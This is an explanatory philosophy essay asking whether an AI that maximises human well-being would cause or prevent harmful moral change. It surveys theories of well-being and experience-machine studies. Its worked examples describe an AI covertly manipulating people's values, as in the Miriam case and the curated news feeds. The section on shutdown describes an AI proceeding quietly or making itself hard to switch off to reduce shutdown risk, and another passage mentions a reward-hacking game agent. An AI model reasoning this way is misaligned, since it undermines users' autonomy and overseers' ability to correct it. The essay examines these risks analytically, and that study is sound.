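# Would an AI that maximises human well-being prevent moral change that people regard as harmful?

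## What exactly is being asked?

The question is whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system that aims only at human well-being would, because of that aim, prevent the moral changes that people regard as harmful. Well-being means how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A moral change is a lasting shift, in one person or a whole society, in what people hold to be right, wrong or owed to others. People look forward to some of these changes and dread others. An AI system acts on an objective that its makers choose, and human well-being is an obvious candidate for a very capable system. Besides affecting health and income, such a system would advise people, teach their children and answer their questions about how to live, which over the years could change their moral views.

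A participant in an online discussion in May 2012 made the question more specific by imagining an AI that maximises *subjective* human well-being, which is more than bodily pleasure and depends on facts about each person's mind. The AI models that well-being at least as well as the best human judges of other people could. It cannot rewire brains, so it can change what people value only by means that humans already have, such as argument, example, advertising or deceit. Discussions of AI and human values often stop at direct tampering with the brain, and the participant asked whether anything would still go wrong without it. The participant guessed that little would, because if people hated what the AI was doing to them, their hatred would itself make them worse off.

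### What the assumptions set aside

The assumption of competent modelling removes a very large problem. AI alignment is the effort to make powerful AI systems act in line with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part (how to encode values so that a system reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to encode). Much can go wrong in the technical part alone. Gabriel describes an artificial agent that was rewarded for its score in a racing game and went round in circles, scoring highly without ever finishing the race. An AI that pursued a crude stand-in for well-being, such as the number of smiles it could see, might similarly succeed by that measure without making people better off. An accurate definition of well-being would also be hard to write. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion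 and Machine Ethics*, draw on moral philosophy, the psychology of motivation and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and difficult to specify.

The 2012 set-up assumes that the AI has a solution to all this. That is a strong assumption, but it rules out misunderstanding as the explanation if the AI still brings about moral changes that people regard as harmful. Even so, a perfect model of how a person measures her well-being today does not settle which measure applies after her values have changed.

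The ban on rewiring brains stops the AI from making people content with anything by direct intervention, so it has to work through what people see, hear and think about. How much this restricts the AI depends on how the ban is read. If the AI may do only what an average neighbour could do, it is nearly harmless. If it may use any *kind* of method that humans use, with greater skill and patience and with millions of people at once, the restriction is much looser. Ordinary upbringing and persuasion have produced pacifist sects and totalitarian movements, and advertisers persuaded much of the world that an engagement calls for a diamond. The second reading is more realistic, since there is little reason to expect a capable AI to be only as persuasive as an average person. That reading still rules out some methods, such as putting a person in a simulated world.

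### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three families. According to hedonism, the first of these, well-being is the balance of pleasant over unpleasant experience. Two lives that feel the same therefore go equally well, even if their circumstances differ.

Desire theory equates well-being with getting what one wants. The desires that count are a person's actual desires in the simple form of the theory, and those the person would have if informed in a more demanding form. Feelings are not essential to well-being on this theory. If a mother wants her emigrant son to prosper and he does, she gets what she wants even if she never hears about it.

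According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Knowledge and autonomy are standard entries, though philosophers who accept the theory disagree about the rest of the list.

Suppose a woman spends a year learning the cello. A hedonist would say the year did her good if it brought her more enjoyment than misery. A desire theorist would say it did her good if she wanted to play and now can. An objective-list theorist may count the skill itself in her favour, even if the practice bored her and she only took it up to please her father. Most of the time the theories agree, and an AI that improved people's health, friendships and freedom would do well by any of them. They disagree much more once the AI can affect what people enjoy and want.

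The 2012 wording does not quite identify a single theory. "Subjective" does not fit well with an objective list, and the refusal to equate well-being with pleasure rules out the simplest hedonism, which leaves something close to desire theory. Muehlhauser and Helm lean the same way when they recommend "ideal preference" theories for machine ethics, which are based on what people would want under better conditions. But Gabriel asks whether an artificial assistant should do what a person intends or what is good for that person, and someone who answers "what is good" may have an objective list in mind. So the question has to be considered under all three theories.

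### Which changes are moral changes

Many changes in what people pursue are not moral changes, and some are not even changes in values. In *Premise one*, an essay on whether human values are fixed, Ammann (2023) describes someone who wants a yellow box because she believes it contains chocolates. When she learns that the box is empty, she loses interest in it. She valued the chocolates for their own sake throughout (a final value) and the box only as a way of getting them (an instrumental value), so only her belief has changed.

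The same distinction applies to moral change. A man who has always thought animal suffering is bad, and who gives up meat after learning how farms treat pigs, has changed a belief. Anna, another of Ammann's examples, gives up meat because she has come to think that animals matter morally, so she has changed a final value. The difference matters for the AI because a system that serves people well will tell them many true things, and their conduct will change as a result. Few people would call that harmful. The dispute is about changes like Anna's, although in practice a visit to a slaughterhouse may well change a person's beliefs and final values at the same time.

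A sceptic could reply that final values never change. In Ammann's example, Garry learns to love poetry, but perhaps he valued pleasure all along and merely discovered a new source of it. If every apparent change of values were like this, there would be no deep moral change for an AI to cause or prevent, only better or worse information. Ammann argues against this view that people have limited minds and keep encountering things they have never considered. They cannot already hold a value, even a hidden one, about something they have no concept of. This is convincing for moral values, since it is hard to believe that a medieval farmer had a hidden opinion on what people owe to a frozen embryo.

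Ammann adds two conditions for moral change. The change must show in how a person reasons and acts, and the person's values could have developed differently. Someone who obeys at gunpoint has not changed her values, so a tyranny that secures only outward compliance has not produced a moral change. If a change was inevitable, it makes no sense to ask whether an AI should have prevented it.

Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. One value can replace another, as with Anna. A person can add a new value, as when Bob comes to value compassion while still valuing courage. Or a person can refine a value they already hold. Clara once took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also forbids misleading people with true ones. People probably object mostly to replacement, since the other two leave their present values in place.

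Garry's poetry also points to a distinction between morals and tastes. People seldom mind the thought that their tastes will change. Someone who dislikes haute cuisine can set out to acquire a liking for it, and if he succeeds he has lost nothing that he thought he should keep. But a person who thinks torture is wrong does not think it would become acceptable if she stopped minding it. She thinks she would have become worse, or blind to something. So although she can happily leave questions of taste to her future self, what she now believes gives her a reason not to trust that self's verdict on moral questions. This is why a promise that people will be content afterwards reassures them so little about moral change.

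### Harmful in whose judgement, and when?

The phrase "people regard as harmful" is ambiguous. People may mean that a change would make their own lives go worse, or that it would be wrong whatever it did for their lives. "People" may be those who undergo the change or others who have to live beside them, and the two groups can disagree, as slaveholders and the people they enslaved did about abolition. A judgement that a change is harmful can also be mistaken. Gabriel makes the general point that people's existing beliefs do not establish what ought to be done.

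The most troublesome ambiguity in the question is when people regard the change as harmful. They can judge a moral change before they undergo it (the prior judgement), and they or their successors can judge it once it has happened (the later judgement). Each judgement can be favourable or unfavourable, which gives four cases.

| Prior and later judgement | Everyday example | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
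| Rejection before and after | A nurse fears that overwork will make her indifferent to her patients. It does, and she is sorry. | The Khmer Rouge in Cambodia (1975–79) taught children to put the organisation above their parents. Most Cambodians hated this then and hate it now. |
| Rejection, then acceptance | A student despises a closed religious group, joins it after a bereavement, and is now at peace with having cut off his family. | Most white Americans in the 1950s disapproved of marriage between black and white people. Most of their successors approve. |
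| Acceptance, then rejection | A young trader wants to become ruthless, becomes so, and at fifty wishes he had kept his scruples. | Many educated Americans and Scandinavians of the early twentieth century welcomed the idea that the state may sterilise people it judges unfit. Their successors condemn it. |
| Acceptance before and after | A woman resolves to become more honest with her friends, manages it and is glad. | After the First World War many people hoped that states would come to see conquest as wrong. Most people now do see it that way. |

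When people reject a change both before and after it happens, all their judgements count in favour of the AI preventing it. Clean historical examples are hard to find, partly because people who feel this way about a change tend to undo it when they can. People do sometimes have attitudes they wish they did not have, and the nurse regrets her current attitude in this way.

There is also little dispute when people accept a change both before and after it happens, provided that their acceptance is all that matters. Other things may matter too, because two generations can both accept a change that harms people neither of them thought to consult.

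The trader is a harder case. An AI that can foresee his regret should presumably warn him. If he listens and goes ahead anyway, the AI faces an old question about paternalism, which people answer differently even when they agree on all the facts.

The real disagreement is over the student and the change in attitudes to marriage. Both fall in the same row of the table, yet most people today would be glad that attitudes to marriage changed and uneasy about what happened to the student. Following the prior judgement would have kept the student out of the group, but it would also have meant accepting the white majority's opposition to mixed marriage in the 1950s. Following the later judgement means approving of both changes. The later judgement has a particular weakness as evidence, because the change being assessed also produced the judgement. The student's peace of mind may show that he was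 wrong about the group, or only that the group is good at changing people's minds. The prior judgement is not necessarily better, since some earlier process had also shaped the opinions of those who opposed mixed marriage.

### Refraining, preventing and promoting

Preventing a moral change is also different from not causing it. Suppose the people of a town slowly stop feeling that they owe care to their ageing parents, and most of them would have called this a change for the worse if asked in advance. An AI that advises the town's families could avoid causing the change by giving no advice that weakens the sense of obligation. It could prevent others from causing it, for example by arguing against a popular writer who calls filial duty a superstition, or by making her writing harder to find. Or it could promote the change by easing people's guilt until they no longer felt they were doing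 anything wrong.

Refraining is the most modest of these, but it is harder than it looks. If the AI finds every elderly parent an excellent nursing home, it may weaken their children's sense of obligation without ever mentioning morality. Preventing others from causing the change requires more power and raises more objections. The writer has a right to make her case, and an AI that stops citizens' arguments from changing their town's values is also shaping those values. Someone could therefore want an AI that never corrupts anyone without wanting it to guard public morals.

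Ordinary morality gives weight to these distinctions. A doctor must not lie to her patients, but she has no duty to stop everyone else from lying to them. A pure maximiser has no built-in reason to make the same distinction, because a loss of well-being counts the same in its total whether the AI caused it, allowed it or failed to notice it. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain as much numerical reward as possible, shares this structure with act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever creates the most happiness. Rights forbid doing certain things to a person, however large the benefit to others, and Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by optimisation will respect them. The AI in the 2012 discussion has no rights to respect, so whether it refrains from a moral change, prevents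 it or promotes it depends entirely on which course it expects to yield the most well-being.

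## Why would a well-being maximiser resist a moral change that people reject?

The participant who posed the question in 2012 guessed that the AI would resist a moral change that people reject, and had to defend that guess against many critics. On this view, people's hatred of a change lowers their well-being, so the AI has a reason to avoid the change even though nobody has told it to respect anyone's morals. Other considerations support the same conclusion, and the full argument is as follows.

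1. The AI chooses whichever course of action it expects to yield the most human well-being in total.
2. It predicts people's reactions to a moral change at least as well as the best human judges could.
3. A moral change that people reject costs well-being, because it distresses them, leaves them with regrets, damages their society or takes away control over their own lives. It may also provoke them into shutting the AI down.
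4. These costs are greater than whatever well-being the change brings.
5. The AI has an alternative that avoids the change at a lower cost.

Conclusion: the AI will avoid the change.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. The scenario assumes the premises about the AI's aim and its ability to predict. When the AI itself would cause the change, it usually has an easy alternative, which is to leave people's values alone. When a preacher or a political party would cause it, the AI would have to interfere, and the resulting quarrels also count against interfering. The argument therefore more easily supports refraining from causing a change than preventing others from causing one. Most of the dispute is about the fourth premise, which is a claim about quantities.

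### Distress at the prospect

People who expect a moral change for the worse suffer before it arrives. For example, parents who learn that their school's AI tutor will teach children that a promise binds only while it is convenient might lose sleep, argue with the head teacher and stop trusting the tutor. An AI that maximises well-being has to count these harms against the change. This reason applies whenever people reject a change beforehand, even if they would later have been glad of it. It doesn't apply to someone who welcomes the change, such as a young trader who looks forward to becoming ruthless.

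The critics replied that persuasion has already led people to hold almost every kind of value. People have persuaded one another to adopt both Nazism and Jainism, an Indian religion whose followers try to avoid harming any living thing. Religious founders had only human methods, and an AI could start a religion or adapt an existing one. Even a company can change values on a small scale, as De Beers did with diamonds.

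The participant accepted that people are malleable but denied that anyone can be persuaded of anything regardless of its merits. The participant mainly replied that other countries went to war rather than submit to Nazism, and that many Germans disliked it too. The Nazis did not care about the outrage or the deaths, but an AI that maximises well-being would "by definition". The participant expected critics to suggest conditioning children from birth, and answered that this would outrage the rest of humanity, an outcome the AI is trying to avoid.

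Diamonds and Jainism pose a bigger problem for this reply than Nazism does, because they spread without much outrage. But few people rejected them, so they are poor examples of a moral change that people reject.

Critics also pointed out that the Allies won because they were stronger, and that most of the world would probably not have intervened if Germany had persecuted its own minorities without invading anyone. Both claims are plausible, but neither weakens the argument much, because opposition counts even when it fails. The participant granted that the Nazis could have won, but added that their victory would have left a great many people wildly unhappy. The misery of a persecuted minority also lowers total well-being, whether or not another country intervenes.

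The participant had dismissed the idea of an AI that commits mass murder to make people happier, because it contradicts the assumption that the AI models well-being competently. In a better objection, one critic replied that Lenin probably understood other people better than most of us do, and thought he was leading the world into a prosperous new era. He presumably did not want peasants to resist him, but their resistance did not stop him. Assuming competence answers this objection if Lenin merely miscalculated, but not if an AI correctly calculates that a change is worth the outrage.

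In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick asked in *Methods of Ethics* what a utilitarian should do about reforms that offend accepted morality. He argued that the reformer must count the pain of other people's disapproval and the loss of his own power to do good once they distrust him. But he thought the prospect of these harms was "not decisive", because moral reformers regularly face them. The harms range from slight distrust to social exclusion, and a reformer who moves too early may suffer far more than one who waits a few years. An AI that reasoned this way might delay an unpopular but otherwise beneficial change until people would mind it least, rather than abandon it.

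How much distress counts against a moral change also depends on how long it lasts. In *Losing Hurts*, Pierce, Rogers and Snyder (2015) studied how Americans felt after their party lost the 2012 presidential election. The loss hurt them about twice as much as the Newtown school shootings hurt respondents with children, or the Boston Marathon bombings hurt respondents living in Boston. Within about a week the effect appeared to have gone. An AI adding up well-being over decades would give little weight to a week of misery, however sharp. Election losers keep their convictions and can vote again in four years, so parents who watch their children grow up with values the parents find repugnant might grieve for much longer. Still, the study gives us reason not to assume that an intense outcry will last.

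The argument from outrage therefore holds only if people foresee the change, are very upset by it and stay upset. A slow change might never provoke an outcry.

### War, persecution and poverty

Some moral changes cause harm that depends little on what people think of them. A people that comes to see its neighbours as vermin is more likely to attack them, and one that treats contracts as optional will find it hard to trade. Before 1914 many educated Europeans believed that war ennobled people, but their approval did not reduce the casualties. This reason for resisting a change can therefore apply in all four cases, even when people accept the change both before and after it happens.

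The argument that the AI would resist assumes that the change really would harm people and that the AI can foresee this. Cruelty that hurts only animals would not count, because it does not reduce total human well-being. Many moral changes that people dread would not start wars or ruin anyone.

The participant tried to extend the reason to moral change in general. On this view, lasting moral change has mostly followed what works in a complex society. Societies with more successful morals outcompete others, and because oppression and violence tend to have bad effects inside a society, morals have often moved towards tolerance. For example, people abandoned the gender roles of the 1950s because women disliked them and because they wasted what women could contribute. By the time anyone can build a very capable AI, society will be so advanced that it would be hard to push into unproductive values.

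In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick held a more cautious version of this view. He treated common morality as a set of rules, habits and sentiments that is only roughly adapted to general happiness and that people can change only gradually. He therefore thought that a utilitarian would generally conform to it.

A morality can work well enough for a society to last and still make a large part of its population wretched. Rome kept slaves for centuries while it ran law courts, aqueducts and long-distance trade. An AI that maximised well-being would have a reason to oppose a return to slavery because it would count the slaves' suffering. The tendency of complex societies to keep what works would have taken a very long time to protect them.

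### The challenge to name a disastrous set of values

The participant also challenged the critics to name a set of values that an AI could spread by persuasion, that people today would regard as a disaster, and that would make well-being easier to achieve. This is a reasonable demand, because an AI that could change people's values would still need a motive to do so. If the new values made people no easier to satisfy, a well-being maximiser would have little to gain from spreading them.

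The critics suggested several such changes. One proposed that everyone might return to hunting and gathering. The participant replied that this way of life cannot sustain a large, complex society, and that people advanced enough to build such an AI would not be persuaded to adopt it. The critic reasonably asked why a complex society had to be a condition. Other suggestions were compatible with a complex society, which could function well while allowing infanticide or holding everyone to the gender roles of the 1950s.

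The participant concluded that none of these was a doomsday that persuasion alone could bring about, and that nobody had shown why the AI would prefer such values. The first objection is too demanding, because the question is about harmful moral change, which need not end the world. As one critic said, a permanent return to 1950s gender roles would be very bad without destroying society. The second objection has some force, since the critics mostly described bad outcomes without explaining how those outcomes would raise anyone's well-being.

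A better candidate than any of these is a morality that treats ambition as a vice and teaches people to be content with the station they were born to. Preachers have taught versions of it for centuries, and complex societies have lived by it. People who want little are easier to satisfy, so the AI would have a reason to favour this morality that it doesn't have for the other candidates. Most people today would hate to see their grandchildren brought up this way. Whether the AI would gain on balance depends on whether the grandchildren would accept it.

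### Control over one's own life

Most people want to direct their own lives, including having a say in what they come to value. The participant argued from this that wiring everyone up to virtual reality machines would not maximise their well-being, because hardly anyone would appreciate losing their autonomy by force. People can object to persuasion for the same reason. A man might be willing to hear the case against eating meat, but still be furious to learn that his AI assistant had spent a year selecting his news to make him give it up.

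This reason can apply in all four cases, because the objection is to how the change came about. The woman who resolves to become more honest might be dismayed to find that an AI had planted the resolution. The same objection can also count against an AI that *prevents* a change. The young trader's plan to become ruthless is his own, however foolish, and an AI that quietly steered him away from it would be managing his values too. Autonomy gives the AI a reason to let people make up their own minds, even though some will choose badly.

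All this assumes that the AI's objective includes autonomy. The post *On the fragility of values* uses a toy model to illustrate the danger of leaving it out. In the model, a good objective has a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and the AI's score is whichever component is lowest, so the AI cannot do well by sacrificing any of them. But if the programmers forget autonomy, the AI can sacrifice it without directly lowering its score.

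Suppose all one hundred components stand at 60, and the AI could raise ninety-nine of them to 70 by making every decision itself, but autonomy would fall to 5. Under the full objective, the score would drop from 60 to 5, so the AI would decline. If the objective left out autonomy, the score would rise to 70 and the AI would go ahead.

The 2012 set-up offers some protection, because the AI is supposed to model what well-being consists in for each person, and for most people that includes running their own lives. But even a person who cares about autonomy may not notice losing it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that each person has to discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own value judgements for the user's risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. In their example, an AI assistant pressures someone who believes that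 a forest matters into putting economic needs first, without the person realising it. An AI that counted a loss of autonomy only when people felt it would not count this one.

### The threat of shutdown

People who object strongly enough may switch the AI off. A critic thought that the AI might create new people who were easier to satisfy. The participant replied that the people already alive would be appalled and might shut the AI down, so it would conclude that the plan was not worth trying. The same reasoning applies to a moral change that people reject.

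A well-being maximiser may resist a moral change that people reject because being shut down over it would prevent the AI from doing good later. Suppose the AI expects to add 1,000 units of well-being over the rest of its service, and the change would add another 20. If the change carries a 3 per cent risk of shutdown, the expected loss is about 30 units, more than the change would add, so the AI leaves people's values alone. If it can reduce the risk to 1 per cent by proceeding quietly, the expected loss is only about 10 units, and it goes ahead.

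The threat of shutdown discourages an AI from making changes that people would notice while they can still switch it off. The threat works best when people reject the change beforehand. If they welcome a change and reject it later, the threat works only if they can still switch the AI off at that point and the AI took this into account at the start. The threat also gives the AI a reason to hide what it is doing or to make itself hard to switch off. The participant doubted that an AI could deceive everyone, since people would by then have very advanced security systems. That may be right, but it is a guess about whether people could detect the deception, and the more capable the AI is, the less one should rely on that guess.

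### Regret over the years

Regret can reduce well-being much more than the distress that precedes a change, because people may live with it for decades. This gives the AI a reason to resist any change that people would reject afterwards. The reason applies to the overworked nurse, and also to the trader, whose case the argument from outrage does not cover. It assumes that people cannot easily undo the change and that they keep enough of their old outlook to see what they have lost.

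An AI that measured well-being by people's approval could miss what they later regret. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion received more approval than the baseline in feedback that users submitted. Yet some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the AI regretted it afterwards and said things like "it wasn't me". Regretting a message is far from rejecting a moral change, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the higher ratings may simply mean that people like to defer.

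Whether the AI resists a moral change can depend on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a change makes each person better off by 2 units a year for five years. People then come to reject it, and each of them loses 3 units a year for the next twenty. Each person gains 10 units in the first five years and loses 60 after that, a net loss of 50.

| How far ahead the AI looks | Total per person | Decision |
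|---|---|---|
| 5 years | +10 | Accept |
| 8 years | +1 | Accept |
| 9 years | −2 | Decline |
| 25 years | −50 | Decline |

An AI that considers only the next five years counts only the gain, so it accepts the change. An AI that considers all twenty-five years also accepts it if it values each year 17 per cent less than the year before.

The choice of horizon matters in practice for systems that learn from people's reactions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a recommender system that can show a user clickbait. The clickbait earns more reward at first, but the user becomes disillusioned and later rewards are lower. A system that plans one step at a time always chooses clickbait, and one that plans further ahead does not. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on language models and well-being, chatbots have a similar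 weakness. Developers often train them on people's judgements, collected within a single session, of which reply is better. This favours replies that agree with users and validate them, even when disagreement would serve them better in the long run.

However, a longer horizon does not always make an AI more cautious. Carroll and colleagues also show that it can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, because the AI has more time to make up for the losses the influence causes.

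The AI's decision also depends on how well it can predict people's reactions. Suppose it looks twenty-five years ahead but cannot tell whether people will come to reject the change or remain content with it. If they remain content, they gain 2 units a year, for a total of +50. Rejection would bring an equally large loss, so the AI declines only if it thinks rejection more likely than not. If it puts the chance of rejection at 30 per cent, it expects a gain of 20 and goes ahead. The assumption that the AI models people well is therefore important to the argument, because an AI with the right objective and a long horizon would still bring about a change people regret if it failed to predict the regret.

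Finally, the AI resists the change only if the rejection lasts. If people regret the change for three years and then feel no better or worse than before it, the total is +1 and the AI accepts the change. If they instead come to approve of it after three years and gain 2 units a year for the remaining seventeen, the total is +35. In the original example, the AI declined only because people kept rejecting the change for twenty years, and an AI that can influence what people value may also be able to influence how long they reject a change.

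## Does the answer depend on what well-being is?

The argument that the AI would resist a moral change depends on the premise that a change people do not want lowers their well-being. This premise is true on only some theories of well-being. The theories differ most clearly when people reject a change beforehand but accept it contentedly afterwards, so it is useful to apply each theory to one such case.

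Suppose the AI advises most of the families in a country and sets out to persuade wives to leave decisions about money, work and politics to their husbands. Miriam is thirty-five, runs a plumbing firm and sits on the town council. Today she would find the idea of living that way humiliating. The AI chooses which novels, news stories and examples from friends' lives she sees, and it advises her when she is tired and likely to listen, but it never threatens her or tells her an outright lie. After five unhappy years, she has sold the firm and left the council. For the next forty years she is content, and a little happier than she would otherwise have been, because she worries and quarrels less.

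In real life, husbands with this much power have often beaten their wives or left them penniless. The example leaves out these harms because they would count against the change on every theory of well-being.

### Hedonism and the experience machine

For a hedonist, Miriam's opposition to the new role matters only because of how it makes her feel, so the role doesn't necessarily make her worse off just because she doesn't want it. Suppose that, compared with her life without the change, each of the five unhappy years lowers her well-being by 3 units and each of the forty contented years raises it by 1. She loses 15 units and gains 40, a net gain of 25, so the AI goes ahead. If the AI had worked slowly enough that she never felt distressed, her opposition would not have counted against the change at all.

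Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment he first published in 1974, is the best-known reason for thinking that hedonism leaves something out. The machine can give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and it all seems real to you while you float in a tank with electrodes on your brain. If only the feel of a life mattered, you would be better off in the machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, most people who consider the offer refuse it, and philosophers long treated this as a decisive objection to hedonism. They thought the best explanation for the refusal was that contact with reality is good for people in itself.

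The participant in the 2012 discussion relied on a similar intuition to reject forced virtual reality. But a hedonist can agree that hardly anyone would choose the machine and still think people would be better off inside it.

Researchers have since tested whether the refusals show what Nozick thought. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 of them (84 per cent) preferred reality. About a third of those who refused gave reasons that ignored the terms of the thought experiment, such as doubting that the machine would work as promised. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people, a moral reason that has little to do with their own well-being.

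Status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, might also explain the refusals. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice: he asked undergraduates to imagine that their whole lives so far had been a computer program, and to say whether they wanted to leave it. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

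The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives only the 13 per cent figure, which makes the reversal look more dramatic than it was. That figure comes from the prison version, where reality was plainly unpleasant, and Weijers notes that it represents three people out of twenty-four. In the Monaco version, real life would be luxurious, so it is odd that half the students turned it down unless they were attached to the lives they already had. But that attachment need not be irrational, since leaving the program could also mean losing everyone they loved. Weijers reports that another critic, Smith, ran experiments suggesting that this difference may have greatly exaggerated the bias. De Brigard (2025) still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that status quo bias and aversion to risk may both influence the choice.

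Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the choice. In his version, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. The students judged what would be best for Boris himself, and about 55 per cent chose the machine. An earlier round separated the effect of this half-and-half history from the effect of choosing for a stranger. About 48 per cent recommended the machine to a stranger without that history, and about 60 per cent to one with it, a modest difference on the edge of statistical significance.

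Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's life in the machine was also far more enjoyable. Someone could think that reality is good for people and still recommend the machine because the extra pleasure outweighs it. Rowland therefore rewrote the case so that the two lives would be equally happy, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. Seventy-three of them chose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had either ticked the wrong box or believed, against the instructions, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

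The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a serious mistake that Rowland did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland reasonably replied that people with no preference should have split about evenly, and that only one of the seventy-three said it made no difference. A harder problem is that Boris lost nothing by choosing reality, so even someone almost sure that hedonism is true should choose it for him, in case hedonism is false. The result therefore shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much.

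People seem to think that contact with reality is good for a person, though many would give it up for enough pleasure. That belief counts against pure hedonism, but it does not show that everyone would be worse off in virtual reality. None of these experiments covered people who are forced into the machine.

Miriam's situation is closer to a version of the thought experiment in which a pill gives people pleasant experiences without cutting them off from the world. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick’s experience machine*, found that 29 per cent of participants accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. Miriam also stays in the real world, with a real husband and a real house, and only her feelings about her situation differ from those she now thinks appropriate. A large minority refused even the pill, so some people evidently care whether their feelings fit their circumstances.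 A hedonistic AI would have no reason to care about such a mismatch unless it made somebody unhappy.

### Desires as they occur

On a desire theory that counts desires as they occur, Miriam's not wanting the role does imply that she is worse off in it, but only while she wants her independence and does not have it. The AI still has to add up everything she wants over the years. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes a method that gives each fulfilled desire a positive number and each unfulfilled one a negative number, with larger numbers for stronger desires.

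Suppose that, left alone, Miriam would want three things each year, each with strength 5: to run her firm, to have a say on the council and to control her own money. In a typical year she gets two of them and scores 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. If the AI persuades her, she gets none of them during the five years of transition and scores −15 a year. After that she wants a peaceful home, her husband's approval and a well-run household just as strongly, and she gets all three, scoring 15 a year. Over forty-five years she scores 225 if left alone and 525 if persuaded, so the AI persuades her.

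But Miriam, like most people, also wants not to be manipulated, and this desire can outlast the change. What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about her own life. He argues that, on this theory, deception can make her worse off even if she never discovers it. The same is true of hidden manipulation. If Miriam's desire not to be manipulated also has strength 5, it adds 5 a year to her score if the AI leaves her alone and subtracts 5 a year if the AI manipulates her.

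| What Miriam wants | Left alone | Persuaded | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three desires above, old or new | 225 | 525 | Persuades her |
| The same, and never to be manipulated | 450 | 300 | Leaves her alone |
| The same, but after five years she no longer minds manipulation | 450 | 500 | Persuades her |

Miriam's desire not to be manipulated protects her only as long as she keeps it. If the AI can also talk her out of that desire, it has a reason to do so.

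Most people would doubt that Miriam is better off just because her wants are now easier to satisfy. Parfit isolates this doubt with an example. Someone proposes to inject you with an addictive drug, after which you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The desire becomes painful if you do not fulfil it within an hour, but you will always have plenty of the drug. You would rather not become an addict, and afterwards you will always regret it, though your regret is much weaker than your craving each morning.

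If we add up desires as they occur, the injection benefits you, because it gives you an endless series of strong desires and fulfils every one. Parfit finds this implausible, and creating a desire in order to satisfy it does not seem to do anybody any good. We could ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain wants the pain to stop and would prefer not to have that desire either, so on that theory her pain would not be bad for her.

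Parfit therefore prefers to count only *global* desires, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Both before and after the injection, you would choose a life without the addiction. The morning cravings are not counted separately, because you already took them into account in forming that preference. An AI that followed this version of desire theory would gain nothing by filling people's days with easily satisfied cravings.

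This protects the addict better than it protects Miriam. The addict never stops regretting the addiction, whereas Miriam prefers independence if the AI leaves her alone and prefers her new life if it doesn't. Parfit discusses such contrary preferences in a much milder case. He can spend the evening at a party or at home reading *King Lear*, and he will not regret either choice. If he would be only mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have stayed at home, then staying at home gives him the better evening. By the same reasoning, the subordinate life would be better for Miriam if her later devotion to it were stronger than her attachment to independence would have been. An AI that counted global desires this way would have a reason to make her fervent about her role, because contentment would not be enough.

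Desire theories also raise the question of whether a moral change can harm people who do not undergo it. Parfit imagines an exile who tried hard to be a good parent but whose children's lives go badly, partly because of his mistakes. He never hears of it. On the Success Theory this makes his life worse, even if it happens after his death. An avalanche that killed one of his children would not, because his desire for the child to live was not about his own life. Miriam's mother may have spent twenty years raising her to be independent. It is unclear whether the AI's success with Miriam is more like a failure of that upbringing or like the avalanche. The answer matters a good deal when most of the people who reject a moral change are parents and grandparents.

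### What Miriam would want if she knew more

According to informed-desire theory, Miriam's well-being depends on what she would want if she knew, among other things, how the AI chose what she read. This removes one weakness of relying on her later acceptance, which she may have given without that knowledge. But we still have to decide whether to consider what she would want before her views changed or after.

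If it is Miriam at thirty-five, she learns that she would be content in the role for forty years, and how she would come to be so. She would probably still refuse, since contentment with subordination may be part of what she thinks is wrong with that life. Henry Sidgwick once considered defining a person's good as what she would desire *now* if she could foresee and fully imagine all the consequences. An AI that used this definition would very likely leave her alone.

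Miriam at sixty might react differently to the same information. She might be furious with the AI, or she might shrug and say it did her a favour, as religious converts often do when somebody explains the psychology of their conversion. If she still approves after learning this, and Parfit's method of comparing the strength of preferences applies, the AI may go ahead. Supporters of extrapolated volition, who propose an AI that follows what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, also have to choose whose wishes to start from.

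Knowledge does not guarantee that people will want what is good for them. Parfit cites the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who knows he could do important work in mathematics but prefers to count blades of grass. On informed-desire theory, counting grass could be the best life for him. Subordination could likewise be best for someone who was well informed and preferred it. Sidgwick thought such cases serious enough to abandon the informed-desire definition of a person's good. He held instead that a person's good is what she would want if her desires were in harmony with reason.

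### Contentment that does not count

L. W. Sumner's *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) deals with Miriam's case more directly. On Sumner's view, a person's life goes well for her when she is happy with it by her own standards, but her happiness counts only if it is authentic. Authentic happiness must be informed, meaning that learning the relevant facts would not destroy it. It must also be autonomous, meaning that her standards are really her own and do not come from indoctrination or conditioning into a social role.

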